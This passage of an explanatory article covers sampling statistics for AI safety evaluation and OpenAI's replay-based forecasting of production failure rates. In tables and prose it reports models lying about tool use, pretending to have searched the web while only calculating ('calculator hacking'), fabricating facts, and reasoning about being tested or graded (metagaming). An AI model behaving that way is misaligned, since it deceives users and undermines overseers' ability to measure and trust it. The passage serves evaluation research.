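| E | 0.001 | 0.400 | 160.0 | 0.2 | 400 |
| **Sum** | | | **1,034** | **97.5** | **16,242** |

With 10,000 prompts, the standard errors are

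- proportional: √(0.001034 / 10,000) = 0.00032, or 0.032 points
- equal, reweighted: √(0.0000975 / 2,000) = 0.00022, or 0.022 points
- Neyman: 0.016242 / √10,000 = 0.00016, or 0.016 points

| Design | Prompts in A, B, C, D, E | Standard error | Random draws needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random draw | left to chance | 0.033 points | 10,000 |
| Proportional | 9,000, 600, 300, 90, 10 | 0.032 points | 10,600 |
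| Equal, reweighted | 2,000 each | 0.022 points | 22,500 |
| Neyman | 5,541, 1,167, 1,838, 1,208, 246 | 0.016 points | 41,600 |

Proportional allocation assigns 9,000 prompts to a category where almost nothing fails and only 90 to category D, which accounts for two-fifths of all failures. Equal allocation makes each prompt more than twice as useful.

Equal allocation doesn't always make the estimate more precise. System Y fails mostly in category A, where it fails on 2% of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, equal allocation gives Y's estimated failure rate a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.13 for a simple random draw. The tester could get the same 0.28 by drawing about 2,300 messages at random from the log.

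Testers can also underestimate the standard error of 0.022 points, because they don't know σ(k) and have to estimate it from the results. With 2,000 prompts in category A and a true failure rate of 0.01%, there is an 82% chance that nothing in A fails. The estimated σ for A is then zero, and the formula gives a standard error of about 0.009 points, less than half the true figure. If one prompt in A does fail, it raises the estimated overall failure rate by 0.045 points. Testers shouldn't treat the failure rate of a category with a large share of use as certain just because none of its test prompts failed.

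### How Neyman allocation works, and how it goes wrong

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, explain the rule one prompt at a time. Adding a prompt to a stratum that already has n(k) of them lowers the variance by

P(k)² · σ(k)² / [n(k) · (n(k) + 1)]

A tester who always adds the next prompt where this number is largest gets the best possible allocation. If prompts in some strata cost more to run or judge, the number of prompts in each stratum should be proportional to P(k) · σ(k) / √c(k), where c(k) is the cost per prompt. A stratum whose prompts cost four times as much because they need an expert gets half as many prompts, relative to the others, as it would at the usual cost.

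With the right σ(k), Neyman allocation is never less precise than proportional allocation. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, derives this in one line from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) works out when the simpler designs are optimal for two strata. Proportional allocation is optimal if the standard deviations are equal, and equal allocation is optimal if share times standard deviation is the same in both. For rare failures, σ is close to the square root of h, so equal allocation is optimal when one category has a tenth as much traffic as the other but fails a hundred times as often. This makes precise the intuition that rare categories deserve extra tests because they are dangerous, by showing how much more often they must fail to justify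 equal allocation.

However, σ(k) depends on the failure rates the tester is trying to measure. Suppose a tester runs a pilot of 50 prompts per category on system X. Category A will almost certainly show no failures, so its estimated σ is zero, and the rule assigns it no more prompts. But A makes up 90% of use, and with only 50 prompts it alone contributes a standard error of 0.13 points, eight times the total standard error under the true Neyman allocation. Morikawa and colleagues report that rules of this kind can do more than ten times worse than the ideal after a small pilot. Their own method draws a plausible σ at random for each stratum at every step, so a stratum with few results still has a chance of being sampled. On a set of online comments, its mean squared error was about 7–14% lower than that of equal allocation, a small gain given the extra complexity.

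A simpler safeguard is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each category's pilot results. For system X, this makes the allocation nearly proportional, which wastes prompts but can't perform very badly.

Liu and colleagues guess σ without a pilot. They ask a smaller model each question ten times and measure how consistent its answers are. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with a uniform random draw, on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and image understanding. But they add a constant of 0.75 to an estimated σ that can't exceed 0.5, so they never sample one stratum at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. This keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional, which limits both the gain and the damage from a bad guess. System X's true standard deviations differ by a factor of 40, so the right allocation would help much more there, and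 a wrong guess would do more damage.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling does the same job without strata. The tester draws prompts from any convenient distribution Q, chosen to include more of the likely failures, and corrects each result by its weight w(x) = P(x) / Q(x). With y = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · yᵢ

This estimate is unbiased. A single draw produces prompt x with probability Q(x), and the average of y on that prompt is h(x), so the expected value of one term is Σ Q(x) · w(x) · h(x). Since Q(x) · w(x) = P(x), this sum equals Σ P(x) · h(x), which is the failure rate in use. The average of n such terms has the same expected value. The weight divides by Q(x), so Q(x) has to be above zero for every prompt that users send and the system can fail on.

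The variance is

[Σ P(x) · w(x) · h(x) − r²] / n

and shows where the danger lies. A prompt that can fail and that the tester hardly ever draws has a huge w, and can dominate the sum. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

If each prompt either always failed or never did, the ideal Q would contain only the failing prompts, in proportion to how often users send them. Every term would then equal r and the variance would be zero, but choosing this Q requires already knowing which prompts fail. When replies to the same prompt vary, the best Q is proportional to P(x) · √h(x). For system X's five categories, this Q gives a standard error of 0.016 points, practically the same as Neyman allocation.

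One way to guard against very large weights is to draw some of the prompts from P itself, which Owen calls a defensive mixture. If a tenth of the prompts come from the log, Q(x) is at least P(x)/10 everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. If the original Q was already good, the mixture somewhat increases the variance.

Liu and colleagues adapted an existing method that gives each question its own importance weight, based on how uncertain a smaller model is about it. The adapted versions did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger one, so those questions rarely entered the sample, and when they did, their large weights dominated the estimate. Stratified sampling avoids this problem because all the prompts in a stratum share one weight. For failures too rare for any ordinary sample, however,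 testers have little choice but to use some form of importance sampling.

### Reweighting a benchmark that already exists

If a benchmark publishes results by category, researchers can estimate a failure rate in use without new prompts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI systems with uneven abilities, gives a stratified estimator that replaces the benchmark's weights with each category's share of use and sums the weighted results. The earlier comparison of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B used the same method. These are the figures for Claude 3 Haiku, from the same data that Yu and colleagues collected.

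| Category | Failure rate | Share of queries | Failures per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.7 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 115 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 12 |
| **Total** | | **6.91%** | **128** |

A category can't have more failures than queries, so comparing the two can reveal errors. A table in the main text of Yu and colleagues' paper lists 115 failures per 10,000 queries for violence and extremism, although only 79 in 10,000 queries fall into that category. The table swaps the figures for violence and sexual content, and the paper's appendix lists them correctly.

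As with Claude 3 Opus, the result holds only if the model fails as often on the benchmark's prompts in a category as it does on users' messages in that category. This is doubtful because many real messages about violence are about films or the news. Style may also affect failure rates. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) cites earlier work in which test prompts were typically longer and more structured than real ones, and models used such cues to infer that they were being tested. To address this, the paper has a model write seven more natural versions of each test prompt and keeps the one that a detector scores as most like real use. This removes the most obvious cues, but always keeping the top-scoring version produces prompts that the detector rates as unusually natural, rather than a typical sample of what users write. A more direct check is to run a few hundred real messages from the largest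 categories and compare their failure rates with the benchmark's.

Evaluators can also reweight prompts individually. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) trains one statistical model on the prompts of an existing coding benchmark and another on those of a new one, then weights each old prompt by the ratio of the two models' outputs for it. This can correct for differences within categories, but only if the old benchmark contains prompts similar to the new ones. The paper's target was another benchmark, which is presumably much easier to model than the messages of millions of users.

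Weighting can't make up for a category with no test prompts, but the tester can still calculate limits on the failure rate. If a tester leaves out category D, the other four contribute 0.065 points to system X's failure rate, and D could add between 0 and 0.9 points, its whole share of use. The rate in use is therefore between 0.065% and 0.965%. Scaling up the remaining shares to add up to 1 hides this uncertainty, because it assumes that D fails about as often as the other categories do on average. It gives 0.066%, when the true rate is 0.11%. The tester has to write prompts for D or report the missing share.

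If nobody knows the usage shares, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* suggests reporting how much the categories' error rates vary, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. If this value is high, reweighting could change the score a lot, but the value doesn't show in which direction. Systems X and Y have similar values (1.46 and 1.55), yet equal weights overstate X's failure rate and understate Y's. The paper predicts that benchmarks will be too optimistic, because in its model people spend more time in the areas where the system is weak, but system X's users spend more time where it is strong.

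### A few prompts with most of the weight

Unequal weights usually make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, n, when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. Owen estimates the chance that a small software project with an expected length of about 18 days takes more than 70. He first drew 10,000 simulated projects in which every task took four times as long as usual. The effective sample size was 4.9, and a single simulation carried 43% of the weight. Printing the largest weight as a share of the total is enough to spot this imbalance.

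*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) offers some evidence that such warnings are useful. Across five datasets, the effective sample size as a fraction of the actual sample size, the largest weight and the amount of missing coverage all correlated with the bias of the reweighted estimates. The paper stresses that five datasets is a small number.

But the formula depends only on the weights, not on which prompts fail. For 2,000 prompts in each of the five categories, it gives 2,455, which suggests that three-quarters of the effort was wasted. Elvira (2018) explains that effective sample size properly involves the ratio of the variance under plain sampling to the variance of the weighted estimate. By that measure, the same 10,000 prompts are as precise as 22,500 random draws for system X and about 2,300 for system Y. The formula is nearly right for Y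 but too low by a factor of nine for X, because X's failures are mostly in the categories with small weights.

The discrepancy is even bigger in Owen's improved version, where he lengthened only the four tasks that determine when the project finishes and ran 200,000 simulations. The formula gives an effective sample size of 7,470, but the variance of the estimate he wanted was about 1,200 times smaller than with plain sampling. A low effective sample size is a good reason to check the weights, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is bad.

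### Paraphrases that count as separate prompts

A sample can also shrink because its prompts resemble one another. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the next. The *design effect*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, measures the cost. It is the actual variance divided by the variance of an equally large simple random sample, and for groups of equal size it is about

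design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per group, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between groups. Dividing n by the design effect gives another kind of effective sample size. Kaur calculates that 25 versions of each prompt with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which makes it 84% wider in this example.

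Real correlations can be far higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with questions built from a set of rules, about 45 per rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, so the benchmark was equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. Accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

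The correction applies to a single model's rate. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes from its wider margins that three leading models can't be told apart, but those models answered the same questions, and a question's difficulty affects all of them. *Who Gets Named* points out that the grouping improves precision when models are compared on shared prompts, so the usual correction would go in the wrong direction.

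However many replies a tester samples from one prompt, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent replies, where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, Broadwater's 100 replies to each of about 90 prompts would be worth about 180 independent replies. The same limit applies to repeated verdicts from an AI judge. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item of one dataset ten times, and the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A tester with money for 10,000 replies should generally spend it on 10,000 different prompts.

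Random samples of real messages suffer less from this problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that visitors to the Arena website so rarely reuse a prompt that allowing for repetition left the standard errors practically unchanged. But messages from the same user can still resemble each other. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends putting the average group size into the formula when groups are unequal. This can badly understate the design effect when a few people are very active. The tax chatbot's 100 users sent 1,080 messages, or 10.8 each on average, and at a correlation of 0.05 that average gives a design effect of 1.5. The correct figure is 4.7, because a typical message comes from a user who sent about 75.

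A group of questions can be a stratum instead of a cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Four pairs were too close to call when the questions counted as independent, and six when the paper treated the 14 subjects as clusters of about 859 questions each. With clusters that large, a correlation of 0.01 within subjects gives a design effect of nearly ten. Treating the subjects as clusters is right if the 14 stand for a wider range of subjects that the test might have included. If someone only cares about those 14, they are strata, and the differences between them aren't due to chance.

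The correlation also depends on what the tester is estimating. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes 1,000 rows of data that gave as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. So a tester who changes the harm score at which a reply counts as a failure should recalculate the design effect, using the pass or fail verdicts instead of the scores.

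### Strata that are too coarse and weights that are too old

Merging categories can bias the estimate if the prompts are hand-written, but not if the tester draws at random from real messages within each stratum, since the sample then reflects the real mix of topics. Suppose a tester merges C, D and E into a single "sensitive" stratum with 4% of use, and writes equal numbers of prompts for the three topics. The stratum's measured failure rate is 8.7%, but the rate among real messages is only 2.4%, because three-quarters of those messages belong to C, where failures are less common. After reweighting, system X's estimated failure rate is 0.36%, more than three times the true rate, even though the weights of the strata are all correct.

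A tester can check whether a large stratum is too broad by splitting it by topic, language or length and comparing the parts. The stratum needs dividing if both the parts' failure rates differ sharply and their proportions differ between the test and the log. Strata can also be too narrow, because some then contain one prompt or none.

Outdated weights are easier to correct if the tester has kept the failure rate of each stratum. The tester can multiply each rate by the stratum's new share and add the results to get the new overall rate, without running any more prompts. Doing this with the shares from each of the last twelve months would show how much the overall rate depends on the season. It won't reveal a change in what people ask *within* a stratum, which the tester can notice only by continuing to draw fresh messages from the log.

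## Replaying real conversations through a new model

A random draw from the log gives the right mix of requests, but every reply in it came from a model already in use. A developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't yet have any public conversations with it. One solution is to take real conversations with the old model, remove the last reply from each and let the new model answer instead. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation. Its June 2026 paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compares forecasts made this way with the failure rates measured after release.

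### How a replay works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will misbehave.

1. The researchers pick users' messages uniformly at random from recent GPT-5.2 traffic. For each one they keep the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setup that imitates the real product.
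3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list, fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast, which they then freeze.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 traffic and compare.

Because the first step draws uniformly from the log, each kind of prompt appears in the sample, on average, in proportion to its frequency in the log, and no further weighting is needed. In the notation used so far, the forecast is the average of the new model's h over the old model's P.

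In the paper, r(X → Y) is the share of bad replies when model X answers conversations from model Y's deployment, and r(X) is the share once X is in use. The forecast uses r(5.4 → 5.2) to estimate r(5.4). The estimate can be wrong if people send GPT-5.4 different messages than they sent GPT-5.2, or if the replay doesn't quite reproduce the product.

Only the last reply comes from GPT-5.4, while the earlier ones in the prefix still come from GPT-5.2. Some conversations in the sample would not have gone as far if GPT-5.4 had answered from the start and refused. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement, so they kept the simpler method.

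### What the study measured

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The researchers included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which other companies' software uses to call the model) and the coding tool Codex, as well as Temporary Chats and any conversation with an attached file. The rates therefore describe ordinary chat much better than business or agent use.

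Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 were unsafe or disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each real or replayed conversation.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. Suppose a category has a true rate of 5 per 100,000 replies, and the grader wrongly flags another 5 per 100,000. The forecast and the later check could then agree on 10 per 100,000, twice the true rate. Graders do make such mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, attributes a poor score on hateful content to requests for translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

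### Challenging Prompts against production

OpenAI already had a safety test built from real messages. Challenging Prompts consists of conversations from production (OpenAI's word for real use) that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine of the 20 categories. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in production | Test rate divided by production rate |
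|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% | 56.0 | 340 |
| Violence | 9.1% | 11.4 | 800 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% | 13.2 | 580 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% | 5.0 | 940 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 88.7 | 44 |
| Hate | 2.1% | 17.8 | 120 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% | 24.9 | 84 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 7.2 | 125 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.8 | 0 |

The test failure rate for violence was more than twice the rate for sexual content, but in production, failures involving sexual content were nearly eight times as common as those involving violence. The nine test rates average 5.5% when weighted equally, whereas the nine production rates add up to 0.225% of replies, or slightly less if some replies are counted in two categories.

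Equal weighting accounts for only part of this gap. OpenAI selected these prompts because they were difficult, so the gap shows the effects of selection and equal weighting together. For each category,

test rate / production rate = (1 / category's share of messages) × (failure rate on test prompts / failure rate on real messages in the category)

The first factor reflects how rare the subject is, and the second how much harder the selected prompts are. The paper doesn't give each category's share of messages, so outsiders can't separate the two properly. Sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat queries. If its share were the same in ChatGPT, rarity would account for a factor of roughly 17 and selection for a factor of roughly 2.6. But the same calculation for self-harm, which made up 0.05% of WildChat queries, implies that ordinary messages about self-harm fail twice as often as the ones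 selected for difficulty. That is hard to believe, which suggests that WildChat's shares don't match ChatGPT's.

A model can also pass every test prompt and still fail in real use. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the non-violent wrongdoing prompts, but in production it failed 11.4 times per 100,000 replies. On extremism, none of the four models in the study failed the test, but their failure rates in production ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

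OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that the error rates on these test prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". In the GPT-5.5 card, the model failed on 17.8% of the harassment prompts, while the replay forecast was about 0.056% of replies.

### Will a failure become more or less common?

A test that gets the failure rate wrong could still be useful if it correctly showed whether the rate rose or fell from one model to the next. The researchers looked at 27 changes, covering nine categories across three releases. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

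| | Replay right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large changes | 12 | 7 |
| 14 small changes | 8 | 9 |
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |

OpenAI's headline comparison is the first row, where replay scores 92% and Challenging Prompts 54%. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses there are on extremism, where its score stayed at zero and the researchers counted a tie as wrong. That is a fair criticism of the test, because it can't detect changes in something it never elicits. But extremism is so rare that the production rates are based on a handful of flagged replies. Excluding extremism, replay was right on 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. Over all the remaining changes, large and small, the two are nearly even, at 17 of 24 for replay and 16 of 24 for Challenging Prompts.

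However, Challenging Prompts may have predicted the direction of changes by luck, because the GPT-5.5 card gives different scores for the same older models. GPT-5.2 fails on 7.3% of hate prompts in the card and 2.1% in the paper, and GPT-5.1 fails on 1.0% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing in the card and 16.3% in the paper. OpenAI explains that the card tests the latest versions of older models and that results vary somewhat. With the card's figures, GPT-5.4 looks better than GPT-5.2 on hate and on sexual content involving minors, though both kinds of content became more common in production. Challenging Prompts would then have been right about the direction of only 5 of the 13 large changes. Because its results can change this much, it isn't much of a guide to whether a failure will become more or less common.

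### How close the forecasts came

Replay also forecasts the rate of failures. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

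A correlation across categories this different is easy to get, since anyone who knows that deception is common and extremism rare is already halfway there. A harder test is to beat the simplest possible forecast, which is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Here are the GPT-5.4 results for ten of the 20 categories, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.4 in production | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast from Challenging Prompts |
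|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Conceals uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | – |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 | – |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
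| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Replay forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately, even though that rate tripled. It forecast fabricated facts poorly, and repeating the old rate would have been much more accurate. For the eleven content categories together, the replay forecasts add up to 222 per 100,000, about 30% below the 312 in production, and eight of the eleven forecasts were too low.

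The researchers' main preregistered hypothesis was that replay would forecast better than the old model's rates. The preregistered score was based on how probable each forecast made the actual number of failures, averaged over the 20 categories. Replay did better in 11 of them but not on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two times in three.

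That doesn't show the methods are equally good. Errors in common categories affect this score far more than errors in rare ones, so three categories largely determine it. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking count heavily against replay, and lying about tools counts heavily for it, while the eleven content categories together barely matter. If the fabricated facts category were excluded, replay would have come out ahead. One release with 20 categories was probably too little to settle the question.

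The researchers emphasise that replay was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But in those categories the old rate is, by definition, wrong by at least that factor. In the other nine, the old rate is within that factor, and replay was more accurate in only three. Developers can't know before release which categories will change this much, so they can't use replay only where it works best. Still, large changes matter most for a release decision, and the old rate can never predict one.

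The comparison with Challenging Prompts has a complicated history. To turn test scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales for each category, using the test scores and production rates of the three earlier models. They then scored three versions of the comparison:

| Version | Replay better in | p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
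| 20 April, improved replay, outcomes still unseen | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in their code that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. They also found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made replay look better than it should have in the main comparison. Because they already knew the outcomes when they corrected these errors, they say the final p-value of 0.047 doesn't count as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the 6 March forecasts were made before the release, and they don't show a clear advantage.

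The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% but omitted that replay had failed to beat the old model's rates.

### Calculator hacking and other surprises

The worst forecast was for a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The actual rate was about 21 times the forecast and three times GPT-5.2's rate.

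Calculator hacking is also the best example of what the audit in step 3 can do. When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the audit found this behaviour even though nobody had specified what to look for. A benchmark of harmful requests would have missed it, because it is triggered by ordinary questions involving arithmetic. But this was only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

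The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. This threshold is based on a sample of 700,000 replies, in which a behaviour that frequent would appear about 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit of production traffic found no such behaviour. The calculation assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the only evidence for this so far is the case of calculator hacking.

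OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not find failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For those, it recommends searching for failures deliberately, and it is trying to make such searches more efficient with a sampling method called LASER.

### Where the errors come from

The researchers separated the two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once they had some:

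r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

Only the setting differs in the first bracket, so it measures how faithfully the replay imitates the product, while the second measures the effect of using different conversations with the model and setting held fixed. If the replay halves the rate of a failure and the older conversations double it, the two errors will cancel out and the forecast will be exactly right.

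Most of the largest errors came from the first bracket. With a perfect imitation of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is surprising, since changes in what people ask would seem to be the main difficulty. It is also encouraging, because developers can repair their own software but can't control their users. The researchers suspect they generated the replies with different software from what real users get, and they say they have since fixed this.

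A developer can measure part of this error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. For GPT-5.2, replay produced 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in production. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54, closer to the true rate of 63.4. But the same method lowers the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing from 12.0, which was nearly right, to 8.0. Of the nine categories with published figures, it improves four and worsens four. The bias evidently differs between models, so a single correction factor won't remove it.

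The privacy safeguards may also cause errors. OpenAI removes identifying information from the conversations before replaying them, and it warns in the GPT-5.5 card that this may cause answers to be wrongly flagged as containing fabricated facts, perhaps more often for one model than another.

Failure rates also drift while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. Some of the drift must come from OpenAI, which updates the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and makes other adjustments after release. A forecast error of 1.5 may therefore be no larger than the difference between two weeks of the same deployment. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but they now think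 the most recent weeks would have been better.

### Replaying public conversations

All the checks against production described here come from OpenAI, because only it has the logs. To test how well outsiders could do, the researchers repeated the replay with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be estimated as 4 or 24. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

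That is better than one might expect from such an old and, as described earlier, unrepresentative collection. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that about two-thirds of their sample had at most two user messages, and that 3% were just a single greeting. They added two older OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in a thousand replies from one that happens once in a million, but not to tell whether a new model is 50% worse than the last.

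The estimates were least reliable for six categories that depend on tools or long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Since the average error over all the deception categories was only a factor of 3.6, a few very large errors probably account for most of the 37-fold difference. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate, so it has some use even for tools.

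Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Some deception categories depend on it, because a false statement counts as a fabrication only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is false. When the researchers hid the chain of thought from the grader, the average error in these categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

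Unlike private logs, public conversations are available for anyone to replay through any company's model. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models they could match, the resulting ranking was nearly identical to one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.973).

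The researchers call the agreement surprising and suggest two explanations. Either models that fail more in everyday use also fail more in dangerous ways, or Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures too. The rankings may also agree simply because newer models do better on both measures, even if the two measure different things. The judge is an OpenAI model, so it might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an older OpenAI model and could have the same bias. These comparisons also don't show whether WildChat gives the right failure *rates* for other companies' models. Only those companies could check that, by comparing WildChat estimates with their own logs.

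### Do models notice that they are being tested?

Replay may also have an advantage over invented prompts because a model may be less likely to recognise it as a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will fail less often on the test prompts than in real use, and reweighting the prompts cannot correct for that. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

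The researchers compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in replay and in a range of conventional tests, using three measures. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it.

| | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
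|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript looks like a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because the separate copy mostly relied on signs that a person would also have recognised, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The conventional tests included mathematics competition questions and coding exercises. The 5% of real conversations that looked like tests were largely homework and people trying out the model. A model that recognises a test when asked also does not necessarily behave differently because of it.

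The other two rows are stronger evidence because they come from the model's reasoning while it was working. The conventional tests still differ greatly. The model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test in most of the scheming tests, but it did so 44% of the time in one about sabotaging a safety evaluation.

Models show slightly less awareness of being tested in replayed conversations than in real use. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because failing tools make models suspicious, and tools fail more often in real use than in a replay that doesn't simulate them.

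Test recognition probably doesn't explain the gap between Challenging Prompts and production. Those prompts also come from real conversations, so they lack most of the usual signs of a test. They differ from production traffic in that OpenAI picked them for being difficult.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replay is hardest for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, reading files, changing them and contacting other services. By the time of the replay, the files have changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

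The researchers therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. To make the simulated tools realistic, they supplied

- the original conversation, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could actually run commands
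- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

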